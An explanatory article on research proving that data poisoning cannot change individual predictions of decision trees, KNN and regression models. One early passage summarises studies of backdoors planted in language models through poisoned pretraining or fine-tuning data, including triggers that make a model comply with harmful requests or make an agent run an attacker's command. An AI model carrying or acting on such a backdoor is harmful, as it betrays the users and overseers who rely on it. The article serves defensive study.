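# Aws Albarghouthi's research on proving robustness to data poisoning

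## What it means to prove that poisoned data cannot change a prediction

Aws Albarghouthi is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. He and several colleagues have applied this approach to data poisoning, which means tampering with a training set to change what the trained model predicts. They aim to prove, for a single prediction, that tampering up to a stated amount could not have changed it.

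The work has produced four tools. Samuel Drews was first author on Antidote (2020), which in effect trains a decision tree on every possible dataset at once. Anna Meyer led the extension, Antidote-P (2021), which handles missing, mislabelled and fake records. Yuhao Zhang was first author on BagFlip (2022) and PECAN (2023), which base their proofs on the votes of many models and work for neural networks. Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni co-authored all four papers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile *Aws Albarghouthi* lists him as an associate professor of computer sciences, and his CV also lists a position as Amazon Scholar at Amazon Web Services.

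### Poisoning, with and without a trigger

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) explains poisoning with the example of a malware detector, a model that learns from example programs to tell harmful software from harmless. An attacker adds a signature, such as a line of code, to some of the harmless programs in the training set. The model learns to treat the signature as a sign of harmless software, so when the attacker puts the signature into malware, the detector lets it through.

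This is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker changes the training data and also alters the test input, usually by adding a trigger (here, the signature). In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training data, perhaps by mislabelling examples so that one particular unmodified program goes undetected. A defence against backdoors must therefore allow for changes to both the training data and the test input. Antidote and Antidote-P handle only trigger-less attacks, while BagFlip and PECAN also handle backdoors.

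Either kind of attack becomes plausible once the training data comes from strangers, through crowdsourcing or the open web. Large language models are the extreme case. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of their training text, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found instead that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes with the size of the model or its training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger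 phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its prompt. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training, where the team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

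Making a model produce gibberish does little harm, and Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Work from 2026 suggests that at least the figure of 250 is specific to that backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed at all three model sizes they tried. It worked with far more poisoned documents, and worked better on larger models. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors planted while fine-tuning an agent, agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not, but the number in that study was about 1,000.

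All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether text planted in the comment sections of public web pages would reach a training set. They estimate that about 0.13% of attempts would survive crawling and filtering, a low rate but enough for an automated campaign to reach 250 documents. They also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues report. The two teams planted different things (a preference for one company over a rival, and a command), so the results need not conflict, but nobody can yet state a general threshold. Relying on a dataset's size for protection looks unwise.

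Albarghouthi and his co-authors tested their own tools on far smaller models than these, mostly classifiers of images and software.

### The case for proof, and its price

Most defences against poisoning are empirical. Someone designs a filter or a training procedure, runs known attacks against it and reports how many it stops. But the next attacker can study the defence before attacking. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) cites empirical defences that later attacks got past, and reports that the ones it tested failed against a backdoor attack on malware detectors when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. A proof, by contrast, covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided that they stay within its assumptions.

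A proof of robustness applies only to the kind of attack it specifies. A proof about an attacker who can add ten examples to the training set guarantees nothing against one who adds eleven, or one who adds ten and also edits the test input. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on other researchers' certified defences. Some of these came with proofs against trigger-less attacks, and others with proofs against evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the test input but not the training data. Backdoor attacks broke both kinds of defence, even though the proofs were correct, because the proofs did not cover such attacks.

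### The definition

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, the Antidote paper in its preprint form, define robustness as follows. Let T be the training set and L the learning algorithm. Then L(T) is the model that comes out of training, and L(T)(x) is that model's prediction for an input x. Let Δ(T), the perturbed set, be all the training sets that are possible under the stated assumption about the attacker. The input x is robust if

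L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

Pointwise robustness means that training on any dataset in the perturbed set gives the same prediction for x. Certifying an input means proving that this property holds for it, and the proof is called a certificate.

Δ describes how the attacker may have changed the training set. Antidote assumes that the attacker may have added up to n points, so its Δ(T) consists of T itself and every dataset that results from deleting up to n points from T. One of these must be the clean original, though we don't know which. BagFlip instead lets the attacker modify existing examples, and PECAN allows insertions and deletions. For backdoor attacks, the prediction must stay the same for every T′ and also for every altered version of x that the attacker could submit. These definitions assume that L is deterministic, meaning that the same data always yields the same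 model. Neural network training normally involves randomness, but fixing the random seed is enough to meet this assumption.

Robustness is defined for one input at a time, so a certificate for one program gives no assurance about any other. The definition requires only that the prediction stay the same when the training data is poisoned within a stated limit, not that it be correct. A learning algorithm that ignored its data and labeled every program harmless would be robust on every input, though it would never detect a harmful program. If a certified prediction is wrong, the certificate proves only that poisoning within the limit did not cause the error.

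There are two ways to read a certificate. If the dataset is clean, the certificate guarantees that an attacker who tampers with it, up to the stated amount, cannot change the prediction. If the dataset is already suspect, the certificate guarantees that the prediction would have been the same had nobody tampered with it. Zhang and colleagues call these views equivalent in the BagFlip paper, which is true for BagFlip because an attacker's edits to features and labels can be undone by the same number of edits of the same kind. Antidote's perturbed set, however, contains only deletions, so its certificates cover points an attacker may have already added, but not points added later.

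### Why retraining on every dataset fails

The most direct way to check the definition is to train a model on every dataset in Δ(T), run each model on x and see whether the predictions agree. Drews and colleagues show how quickly this becomes infeasible. Their running example has 13 training points, of which an attacker may have contributed up to two. There is one way to delete no points, 13 ways to delete one and 78 ways to delete two, so the check requires training a manageable 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to ten deletions, it requires about 10²³, which would take trillions of years at a thousand trainings per second.

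Deletion produces fewer possible training sets than alteration does. If the attacker may alter examples rather than add them, each chosen example can change in many ways. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible training sets at more than 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples and ten changes.

So a proof has to cover all those datasets without checking each one. The group began with decision trees, partly because they are widely used and easy to read, and partly because the usual training algorithms are deterministic. Trees are also known to be sensitive to their training data, where a small change can produce a different tree.

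### How a decision tree learns

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to it. At each step, the training algorithm tries the available tests, each of which splits the data into two groups, and keeps the one that makes each group as uniform as possible.

Drews and colleagues measure how mixed a group is with Gini impurity, a common choice. It is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of the group in each class. A group with only one class has impurity 0, and an even mix of two classes has impurity 0.5. To score a split, they multiply each group's size by its impurity and add the results for the two groups, so a lower score is better.

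In the 13-point example, each point is a number with a colour, white or black. The best question is "is x at most 10?", which puts seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right. The impurity is 7/9 × 2/9 + 2/9 × 7/9, or about 0.35, on the left and 0 on the right. The score is 9 × 0.35 + 4 × 0, or roughly 3.1. A cut that moved one black point from the right to the left would score 4.2, so the algorithm chooses the cut at 10.

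Now take the input 5. It goes left, where 7/9 of the points are white, and the tree predicts white.

### Computing with ranges

Antidote can check, for example, whether the tree would still predict white if an attacker had planted two of the 13 points. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program once on a compact description of many inputs, so that the result covers every outcome those inputs could produce.

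The simplest way to describe many numbers at once is with an interval. If a is between 2 and 3, and b is between 10 and 20, then a + b is between 12 and 23. Computing this range takes two additions, one for the lower ends and one for the upper ends, and the result holds for every possible pair of a and b.

The same idea applies to the share of white points on the left of the tree. Drews and colleagues note that the cut at 10 remains a best split whichever two points are removed. At best for white, removing both black points on the left raises the share to 1, and at worst, removing two white points lowers it to five out of seven, or about 0.71. The share always lies in the interval [0.71, 1], so the prediction is always white, which proves that the input 5 is robust without training 92 trees.

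Interval arithmetic does not always give such a tight answer. It tracks the number of white points, between five and seven, separately from the total number of points, between seven and nine. The lower bound it computes is therefore 5/9, about 0.56. The share can't be that low, because removing two white points also reduces the total to seven. The result is still safe to use, since [0.56, 1] contains every share that can occur.

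That slack does no harm here, but it sometimes prevents a proof. Suppose that up to four points are removed and the split stays where it is. In the worst case, three white points and two black ones remain on the left, so white is still the majority. But interval arithmetic puts the white share as low as 3/9, or 0.33, and the black share as high as 2/5, or 0.40. Because the two ranges overlap, the method cannot prove that the prediction is robust, even though it could not have changed.

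Such a method is sound but incomplete. Its "robust" verdicts are always correct, but it fails to certify some robust inputs, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists. Drews and colleagues' implementation avoids the loss above by computing the exact range of each class's share. Its bounds on the impurities and split scores are still loose because it computes them with ordinary interval arithmetic.

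## Antidote: training a decision tree on every possible dataset at once

Antidote's attacker may have added up to n points to the training set T, so in symbols the perturbed set is

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n},

where |T \ T′| is the number of points missing from T′. The added points can have any features and any labels, but the attacker cannot change or delete genuine points.

Antidote's single run covers all of these datasets. It also covers some that could never arise, and including them can prevent it from proving robustness.

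### Following one path

A training algorithm normally builds the whole tree. But to certify one input x, Antidote needs only the path x takes from the top of the tree to a leaf, because the other branches don't affect the prediction for x.

Drews and colleagues therefore rewrote the learner to build only that path. The new version starts with the full training set, picks the best split and discards every point on the other side of the split from x. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times, called the depth, and stops early if only one class is left or no split separates the points that are left. The prediction is the most common class among the remaining points, as it would be in the full tree.

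This makes the proof much easier, because a huge collection of trees is hard to describe compactly, but along a single path Antidote only has to track which training points are left.

### One pair for many datasets

Antidote runs this learner on a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which stands for every dataset obtained by deleting up to n points from T. At the start, the pair describes the perturbed set exactly. Antidote replaces each step of the learner with one that works on the pair without listing the datasets.

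The simplest counterpart is for class shares. Suppose c of the points in T belong to some class, and let m = |T| − n be the number of points left after n deletions. The class's share is lowest when as many deletions as possible remove its points, and highest when as many as possible remove other points, so it lies between max(0, c − n)/m and min(c, m)/m. For the left side of the cut at 10 in the 13-point example, with n = 2, this gives [5/7, 1] for white and [0, 2/7] for black, as before.

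Antidote uses the shares to compute a range for the Gini impurity of each group, and from that a range for the score of each split. A lower score is better, so Antidote finds the lowest upper bound among the splits. It drops any split whose lower bound is above that value, because that split cannot be the best on any of the datasets. It keeps the others, because each might be the best on some dataset.

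For every split it keeps, Antidote discards the points on the opposite side from x. Usually n stays the same, because all the deleted points could have come from the group that remains. If that group has fewer than n points, n drops to the size of the group. Antidote then moves on to the next level of the tree.

Finally, Antidote checks whether the lower bound on one class's share exceeds the upper bound for every other class. If it does, training on any dataset in the perturbed set gives the same prediction for x, and Antidote certifies x. With white at 5/7 or more and black at 2/7 or less, the prediction would be white.

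### Merging and its cost

When several splits remain, x can end up in several groups of points. The plain version of Antidote merges the pairs for these groups into one before going on. The merged pair has to cover every dataset that the separate pairs cover. Its T is therefore the union of the groups, and its n grows to allow for the points in T that any one group lacks.

Drews and colleagues give an example with nine points (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10), n = 1 and the input 4. Suppose the cuts at 3 and 4 both survive. The cut at 3 sends the input right, to the group 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the cut at 4 sends it left, to the group 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The union of the two groups is all nine points. Reducing the union to either group takes four deletions, and one more point may be missing, so n rises from 1 to 5.

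Before merging, the two groups, with one possible deletion each, describe 12 datasets in total. The merged pair describes 382, nearly all of them mixtures that no split would produce. White's share was at least 3/4 in the group on the right, but the merged pair guarantees only 1/2. Antidote starts the next level of the tree from this vaguer description, so it has to keep more candidate splits, and the next merge is even less precise.

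The "disjunctive" version of Antidote keeps a list of pairs instead of merging them, runs every later step on each pair separately, and issues a certificate only if the same class wins for every pair. This is always at least as precise as merging, but the list can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, and memory and running time grow with it.

### A robust input that Antidote cannot certify

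Even the disjunctive version fails to prove some robust inputs robust, including the input 5 in the 13-point example. The earlier argument that 5 is robust relied on the cut at 10 remaining the best split. That cut does remain the best, but Antidote has to establish this from score ranges, which are too wide here even for n = 1.

With the cut at 10, the left side has eight or nine points after at most one deletion, with a white share between 6/8 and 7/8 and a black share between 1/8 and 2/8. For each class, interval arithmetic puts p(1 − p) between 0.75 × 0.125 and 0.875 × 0.25, or about 0.09 and 0.22. The impurity is the sum over both classes, so it lies between 0.19 and 0.44. Multiplying by the size of the group gives a score between 1.5 and 3.9, since the right side is all black and adds nothing.

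The cut at 4 puts three white and two black points on the left, and four of each on the right. The same calculation gives this cut a score in [3.6, 9.0]. Since 3.6 is below 3.9, Antidote cannot rule out that the cut at 4 is better.

The two cuts' actual scores are far apart. Scoring every dataset with at most one point missing gives 1.75 to 3.1 for the cut at 10 and 5.5 to 6.4 for the cut at 4. The computed ranges are wider partly because interval arithmetic lets p and 1 − p vary independently. They also allow for one point missing from each side of the cut, although only one point can be missing in total.

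The proof fails if the cut at 4 is kept, because the input 5 would then go right, into a group with four white and four black points, where deleting a single point determines which colour has the majority. By the same formulas, nine of the twelve possible cuts remain candidates. The plain version merges the nine resulting groups back into all 13 points with up to eight missing, so either colour's share could be anything from 0 to 1.

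The example is hard to certify because one point is nearly 8% of the data. With 100 copies of each point and n still at 1, the two ranges become roughly [309, 312] and [637, 642]. Only the cut at 10 remains a candidate, so Antidote can certify the input. Certification depends on how large n is relative to the dataset and how much better the best split scores than the others.

### What the experiments found

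Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets, training trees of depth 1 to 4 on each. Two of the datasets contain the same images of ones and sevens from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one in greyscale and the other in pure black and white.

| Dataset | Classes | Training points | Features | Accuracy at depths 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | three flower species | 120 | 4 | 20% to 90% |
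| Mammographic Masses | benign, malignant | 664 | 5 | 81% to 83% |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer | benign, malignant | 456 | 30 | 91% to 95% |
| MNIST, black and white | one, seven | 13,007 | 784 | 96% to 98% |
| MNIST, greyscale | one, seven | 13,007 | 784 | 96% to 99% |

For each test input, they began with n = 1 and doubled n as long as the proof succeeded. An attempt failed if the final ranges overlapped, if memory ran out, or if the run took more than an hour. For MNIST they used 100 randomly chosen test images.

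On greyscale MNIST at depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 images for n = 64, which is about 0.5% of the training set. An input counted as certified if either version of Antidote succeeded. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ datasets. The certification rate is respectable given decision trees' reputation for changing with small changes in the data.

Merging reduced the number of black-and-white images certified, but it saved time and memory. At depth 3 and n = 64, the plain version, which merges, certified 15 of the 100 images, while the disjunctive version certified 52. The disjunctive version used 32 seconds and 1,650 MB of memory on average, compared with 0.7 seconds and 150 MB for the plain one.

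Adding one level of depth raised the disjunctive version's average time from 32 to 933 seconds. At depth 4 and n = 128, it timed out on every image tested, while the plain version still certified one. So the two are worth running side by side, but neither works well when the tree is deep and the poisoning is heavy.

Greyscale images are harder than black-and-white ones because they allow more splits. A black-and-white pixel offers only one, but a greyscale pixel can be split between any two neighbouring values in the data, and deleting points creates new neighbours. Antidote avoids listing all of these splits by treating a threshold as lying somewhere between two values a and b. A point whose value falls between a and b could be on either side of the threshold, so Antidote has to allow for both. This keeps the list of splits short but adds more imprecision. At depth 3, the disjunctive version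 timed out on every greyscale image with only 0.05% of the training set poisoned, or about six images.

On the Iris dataset, one leaf of the depth-1 tree contains an even mix of two species, so deleting a single training example can change the prediction for every input that lands there. Antidote can prove little at this depth because the predictions in that leaf are not robust. At depth 2 the tree can split that leaf, which makes the predictions more stable.

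Drews and colleagues give a much more striking result than these rates in their introduction. For one image of a seven, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 poisoned points, or about 1.5% of the training set, could not have changed the prediction. Checking this by retraining would require around 10⁴³² trees. But they picked this example, and a user should expect something closer to the 38% rate, which was for a third as much poisoning and trees with only two levels.

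*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists, republished the paper in 2023 with a commentary by Martin Vechev, a professor at ETH Zurich. In *Beautiful Symbolic Abstractions for Safe and Secure Machine Learning*, Vechev called the paper's way of handling an intractable number of models "clean, beautiful, and elegant". He had guided the paper's final revisions for the 2020 conference, and Antidote was inspired by work he co-authored on proving that neural networks withstand altered inputs. Still, his praise for the idea seems deserved, since Drews and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to verify robustness to poisoning for an existing learning algorithm.

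In the 2023 version, Drews and colleagues also note that Antidote gives a deterministic guarantee without changing the learning algorithm, unlike defences that modify training and give probabilistic guarantees.

### Telling fragile inputs from unproved ones

When Antidote fails to certify an input, the user doesn't learn why. Of the 62 greyscale images without a certificate at depth 2, some may be fragile, while others may be like the input 5, which is robust even though Antidote can't prove it. The two cases call for different responses, since a fragile prediction may not be safe to use, but a robust one may be fine even without a certificate.

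Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, built a tool that can either prove or disprove robustness for k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the K training points closest to it. The tool uses Antidote's definition of robustness, with the same Δₙ(T), and returns a verdict of certified, falsified or unknown. A "falsified" verdict comes with a set of points whose removal changes the prediction, so anyone can check it.

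Poison can affect a KNN classifier in two ways. It can put misleading points near the input, or it can change K, which the learning algorithm chooses by testing which value best predicts held-out parts of the training data. A poisoned point far from the input can therefore still change the input's predicted label.

The tool begins with a quick test for robustness. For every K the algorithm might choose, the tool takes the K + n nearest points, removes n that carry the winning label and checks whether that label still wins. If it does, and the winner is the same for every K, the tool certifies the input. Otherwise it works out how many nearby points an attack would have to account for, and searches only the removals that include at least that many.

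On MNIST with all ten digits and n = 180, or 0.3% of the training set, Li and colleagues certified 75% of test inputs, falsified 23% and left 2% undecided. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with n = 150, they certified 36% and falsified the other 64%. An earlier tool of theirs, which could only certify, had left the same 64% undecided, so it had already certified every robust input.

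For decision trees, imprecision in the analysis can account for a large part of the missing certificates, as the gap between 15 and 52 certificates on the same images shows. Missing certificates for KNN mostly reflect fragile predictions, but that may not be true of Antidote, because imprecision can build up through a tree's sequence of splits, which a KNN classifier doesn't have.

An attack on trees would help settle the matter by showing where poisoning succeeds. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they describe as the first such attack designed with full knowledge of how the tree trains. The obvious approach is to flip one training label at a time, retrain, keep the flip that does the most damage and repeat. With 5,000 training points and 500 flips, that could mean growing 2.5 million trees.

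Timber saves most of this work because a single flip rarely changes the split at the top of the tree, which depends on thousands of points. Flips more often change lower splits, where few points remain. Timber records which flips would leave each split unchanged and retrains only the part of the tree below the first split that changes. The smaller groups lower in the tree also help explain why Antidote struggles with depth, since n stays about the same as the groups shrink.

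Timber does not fill Antidote's gap, however, because it flips labels, while Antidote's attacker adds points. It is also designed to lower the tree's overall accuracy rather than change one chosen prediction. Calzavara and colleagues extended Timber to random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and found that two existing defences weakened the attack without stopping it. Drews and colleagues tested Antidote only on single trees, and Calzavara and colleagues point out that people rarely use decision trees on their own.

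Studies have found different effects of label flipping on random forests. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), forests trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images lost less than one percentage point with 20% of the labels flipped. The difference in data may be enough to explain the gap. Neither result would replace a certificate, because overall accuracy can hold steady while the prediction for a particular input changes.

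Other researchers have studied the same question for other models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) looks for the smallest set of training labels that could alter one prediction if changed. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, could check those labels and contest the decision if any were wrong. For models that learn by gradient descent, including neural networks, a method called Abstract Gradient Training carries bounds through each update, much as Antidote carries them through each split. Its developers later used exact methods in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026).

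## Antidote-P: certifying against missing, mislabelled and fake records

Antidote's proof holds whether an attacker added the false points deliberately or a clerk entered them by accident. Training data often goes wrong without any attack. For example, a survey may skip low-income neighbourhoods, or managers may give women lower performance scores than they deserve. Such a dataset is hard to repair because nobody knows which records are wrong, but it may still be possible to prove that the errors don't change a particular prediction.

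*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) therefore replaced Antidote's fixed attacker with a bias model that specifies which records may be missing, mislabelled or fake, and how many. A bias model B maps the training set T to a perturbed set B(T), which contains T and every dataset that could have existed without the bias. The definition of pointwise robustness stays the same, except that B(T) replaces Δ(T).

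### Three building blocks

Users write a bias model from three components:

- MISSₘ(T) = {T′ ⊇ T : |T′ \ T| ≤ m}. Up to m records are missing from T, and they could have any features and any label.
- FLIPₗ(T) contains every dataset with the same records as T but different labels on up to l of them.
- FAKEₖ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ k}. Up to k of the records in T do not belong there.

FAKE is the same as Antidote's perturbed set. MISS covers a case that Antidote did not, since a MISS certificate for a clean dataset guarantees robustness to an attacker who later adds up to m points.

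Each component also has a targeted version, which applies only to records that meet a condition. A user might suspect, for example, that up to 1% of the women in a personnel file received an undeserved negative evaluation. The targeted perturbed set is smaller, so more predictions should be provably robust.

Components can also be combined, but their order matters. Suppose one record of a woman with a positive label may be missing, and one woman's label may be wrong. Adding the missing record before flipping a label allows the added record's label to be flipped, while the reverse order does not. Meyer and colleagues prove that the order MISS, FLIP, FAKE produces every dataset that any other order could.

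### One interval for infinitely many datasets

If a feature can be any real number, there are infinitely many records that might be missing, so MISS makes the perturbed set infinite. But the share of a class depends only on how many records have each label. Let c be the number of records in T with a given label. The label's share is lowest if all m missing records have other labels, and highest if they all have this one, so under MISSₘ it lies in

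[c/(|T| + m), (c + m)/(|T| + m)].

Flipping labels leaves the size of the dataset unchanged, so under FLIPₗ the share lies in

[(c − min(l, c))/|T|, (c + min(l, |T| − c))/|T|].

The minimums keep the formula from counting more flips than there are labels to flip. Meyer and colleagues prove that these intervals are as tight as possible, although the corresponding formula for combined models can give a wider interval than necessary.

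Antidote-P uses the shares to compute ranges for the split scores and keeps every split that might be best, as Antidote does. After a split, its analysis must cover the case where all the missing records are on the side that x takes.

Albarghouthi presented this application of program analysis to biased data in a keynote at VMCAI, a conference on program verification, in January 2023, under the title *What Can Program Analysis Say About Data Bias?*

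### Nine job applicants

The paper's running example has nine past applicants with test scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The company hired those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9 and rejected the other five. For the group as a whole, the formulas put the share of hires in [4/10, 5/10] if one record may be missing and in [3/9, 5/9] if one label may be wrong. (The paper prints [4/10, 6/10] and [4/9, 6/9], but one change cannot turn four hires into six.)

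The best single split is whether the score is at most 3. All four applicants who scored 3 or less were rejected, and four of the five who scored higher were hired, so the tree recommends hiring a new applicant who scores 7.

Now suppose the company may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. Two of the rejected applicants are Black, with scores of 1 and 8, so there are three possible datasets, counting the original. Correcting the label of the applicant who scored 8 raises the share of hires on the right from 4/5 to 5/5, and correcting the other label leaves it at 4/5. The share lies in [0.8, 1], which is always more than half, so the recommendation doesn't change.

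If any two labels may be wrong, the lower bound drops to (4 − 2)/5, or 0.4. The share of rejections could then be as high as 0.6, so the two ranges overlap and the proof fails. Two wrong labels really can change this prediction. If the applicants who scored 7 and 9 were wrongly labelled as hires, the best split would still be at 3, but the tree would reject the new applicant.

The argument for [0.8, 1] assumes that the split stays at 3, which it does in all three datasets. Meyer and colleagues state that Antidote-P keeps only that split, but their formulas give the cut at 3 a score in [0, 4] and the cut at 7 a score in [2.6, 6.6]. Because these ranges overlap, Antidote-P would also keep the cut at 7, which sends the new applicant to a group where either label could have the majority. As in Antidote's 13-point example, the problem is the tiny dataset. With 100 copies of each record and still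 only one wrong label, the cut at 3 would be the only candidate.

### How many predictions Antidote-P certifies

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets common in fairness research. They used decision trees to predict whether criminal defendants reoffend (COMPAS, 4,629 training records), whether people earn more than $50,000 (Adult Income, 32,561) and who uses drugs (Drug Consumption, 1,262). The trees had depth 2 for Adult Income and depth 1 for the others, because another level would have added at most one percentage point of accuracy. They were right 83% of the time on Adult Income, 76% on Drug Consumption and only 64% on COMPAS.

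The table gives certification rates when the bias affects up to 0.2% of the training set. The targeted models cover Black defendants recorded as reoffending in COMPAS and women recorded as low earners in Adult Income.

| Bias model | COMPAS | Adult Income | Drug Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISS | 52.9% | 72.8% | 94.5% |
| FLIP | 47.8% | 70.2% | 94.5% |
| MISS and FAKE, 0.1% each | 52.9% | 72.8% | 94.5% |
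| MISS and FLIP, 0.1% each | 50.5% | 71.1% | 92.1% |
| MISS, targeted | 81.9% | 86.6% | – |
| FLIP, targeted | 71.5% | 74.4% | – |

The same percentage is about 65 records in Adult Income, nine in COMPAS and only two or three in Drug Consumption. For Drug Consumption, the certification rate falls from 85.1% with 0.7% of labels flipped to 7.1% with 1% (about a dozen) flipped. Rates can fall this abruptly because a depth-1 tree treats inputs alike when they are on the same side of every surviving split, so those inputs lose their certificates together.

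Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how cleanly each one splits. The best first split leaves an average impurity of 0.45 in COMPAS, compared with 0.35 in Drug Consumption and 0.30 in Adult Income. A value of 0.5 would mean the split separated nothing. As expected, COMPAS has the least clean split and the lowest rates, but Drug Consumption does better than Adult Income despite splitting less cleanly, probably because of the difference in tree depth. When all three datasets use depth-2 trees and 0.2% of labels are flipped, the datasets that split more cleanly have higher rates, at 70.2% for Adult Income, 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS.

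Antidote-P certified fewer inputs against flipped labels than against missing records. With 0.4% of Adult Income affected, it certified 60.9% of inputs under MISS but 34.8% under FLIP. A flip counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting a record and adding it back with another label. It is still a milder assumption than one fake record plus one missing record, because the features stay the same. On COMPAS, 71.5% of inputs were certified with 0.1% of labels flipped, compared with 52.9% with 0.1% of records fake and 0.1% missing. FLIP is therefore the better choice when the features are trusted and only the labels are in doubt.

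Antidote-P uses the disjunctive version of Antidote's analysis, so its running time and memory use rise steeply as more labels are flipped. Certifying one Adult Income prediction took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% of labels flipped, but 5,200 seconds and 60 GB of memory with 0.6%. Adult Income takes the most time and memory of the three datasets because its features have 22,100 distinct values on which the tree might split, compared with 53 for COMPAS.

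### Unequal certification rates on COMPAS

With up to 0.4% of COMPAS labels flipped, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. Meyer and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. The same first split is best for every group, but it leaves an impurity of 0.41 among White women and 0.46 among Black people.

The gap could instead come from the method, if predictions for Black defendants were just as robust but harder to prove robust. To check, the team retrained the tree after each of 10,000 random sets of label flips and looked for changed predictions among 100 test defendants. With up to 3% of labels flipped, they found a change for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. They conclude that the disparity is inherent in the data.

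This supports their view of which group is more fragile, but not of how large the difference is. The gap in the random tests is much smaller than the gap between 50.4% and zero, it appears at a far higher level of bias, and the samples are small, with 100 people divided into four groups. At 0.5% flips, Antidote-P certified 9.3% of test inputs and the random search found counterexamples for 4%, which leaves almost 87% undecided.

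The gap also depends on whose labels the bias is assumed to have affected. If the wrong labels all belong to Black people recorded as reoffending, as over-policing might cause, about half of each group is certifiable at 0.4%, but from 1.1% upwards the rates are 32.9% for White people and zero for Black people. If the wrong labels all belong to White people recorded as not reoffending, as under-policing might cause, the gap nearly disappears and Black men have the highest rate. Antidote-P offers no way to choose between these two models of bias.

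Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A proof based on the wrong bias model may not apply to the real data, and some kinds of bias may not fit their three components at all. A certified prediction can also be incorrect, which matters for COMPAS, where the tree is wrong about 36% of the time. They add that using the data does not mean they endorse predicting recidivism.

### An exact answer for linear regression

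Antidote-P leaves some cases undecided because it uses approximations. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) avoids these approximations by using a simpler model and considering only wrong labels.

Let X be the matrix of training features and y the list of training labels. Least-squares regression has the solution θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and its prediction for an input x is

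θᵀx = zy, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Since z does not depend on the labels, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that wrong labels cannot affect. To find the worst case, the method calculates how far changing each label could move the prediction in one direction, then changes the k labels with the largest effect. It then does the same in the other direction.

In the paper's small example, the labels are 3 and 4 and their weights are −1 and 2, so the prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. If one label may be off by up to 1, changing the first moves the prediction by at most 1, and changing the second moves it by at most 2. So the prediction lies between 3 and 7, and it can reach either value. The method either proves that an input is robust or produces a set of labels that changes its prediction.

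For classification, the model predicts one class if its output is above a cutoff and the other if it is below. With up to 1% of labels flipped, predictions were robust for 84.4% of MNIST ones and sevens, 72.8% of COMPAS defendants and 50.7% of people in the Wisconsin portion of a newer income dataset. All the other predictions were fragile. Antidote-P certified 3.0% of COMPAS predictions at this level, but for a different model, so we can't tell from this comparison how many robust predictions Antidote-P missed.

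The regression results cast doubt on how much of the racial gap is inherent in COMPAS. With 0.5% of labels flipped, predictions were robust for 86.5% of Black defendants and 83.1% of White ones. At 2%, the order reversed, with 40.3% for Black defendants and 56.6% for White ones. If the data alone determined the gap, it should also appear in the regression results at 0.5%, which is about where the decision tree showed its largest difference. The gap must also depend on the choice of model, or else on the imprecision of the tree analysis.

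Developers can also make a regression less sensitive to its labels by penalising large coefficients. On the income data, this lowered accuracy by two percentage points but raised the share of predictions robust to 1% of labels being flipped from 50.7% to 81.0%.

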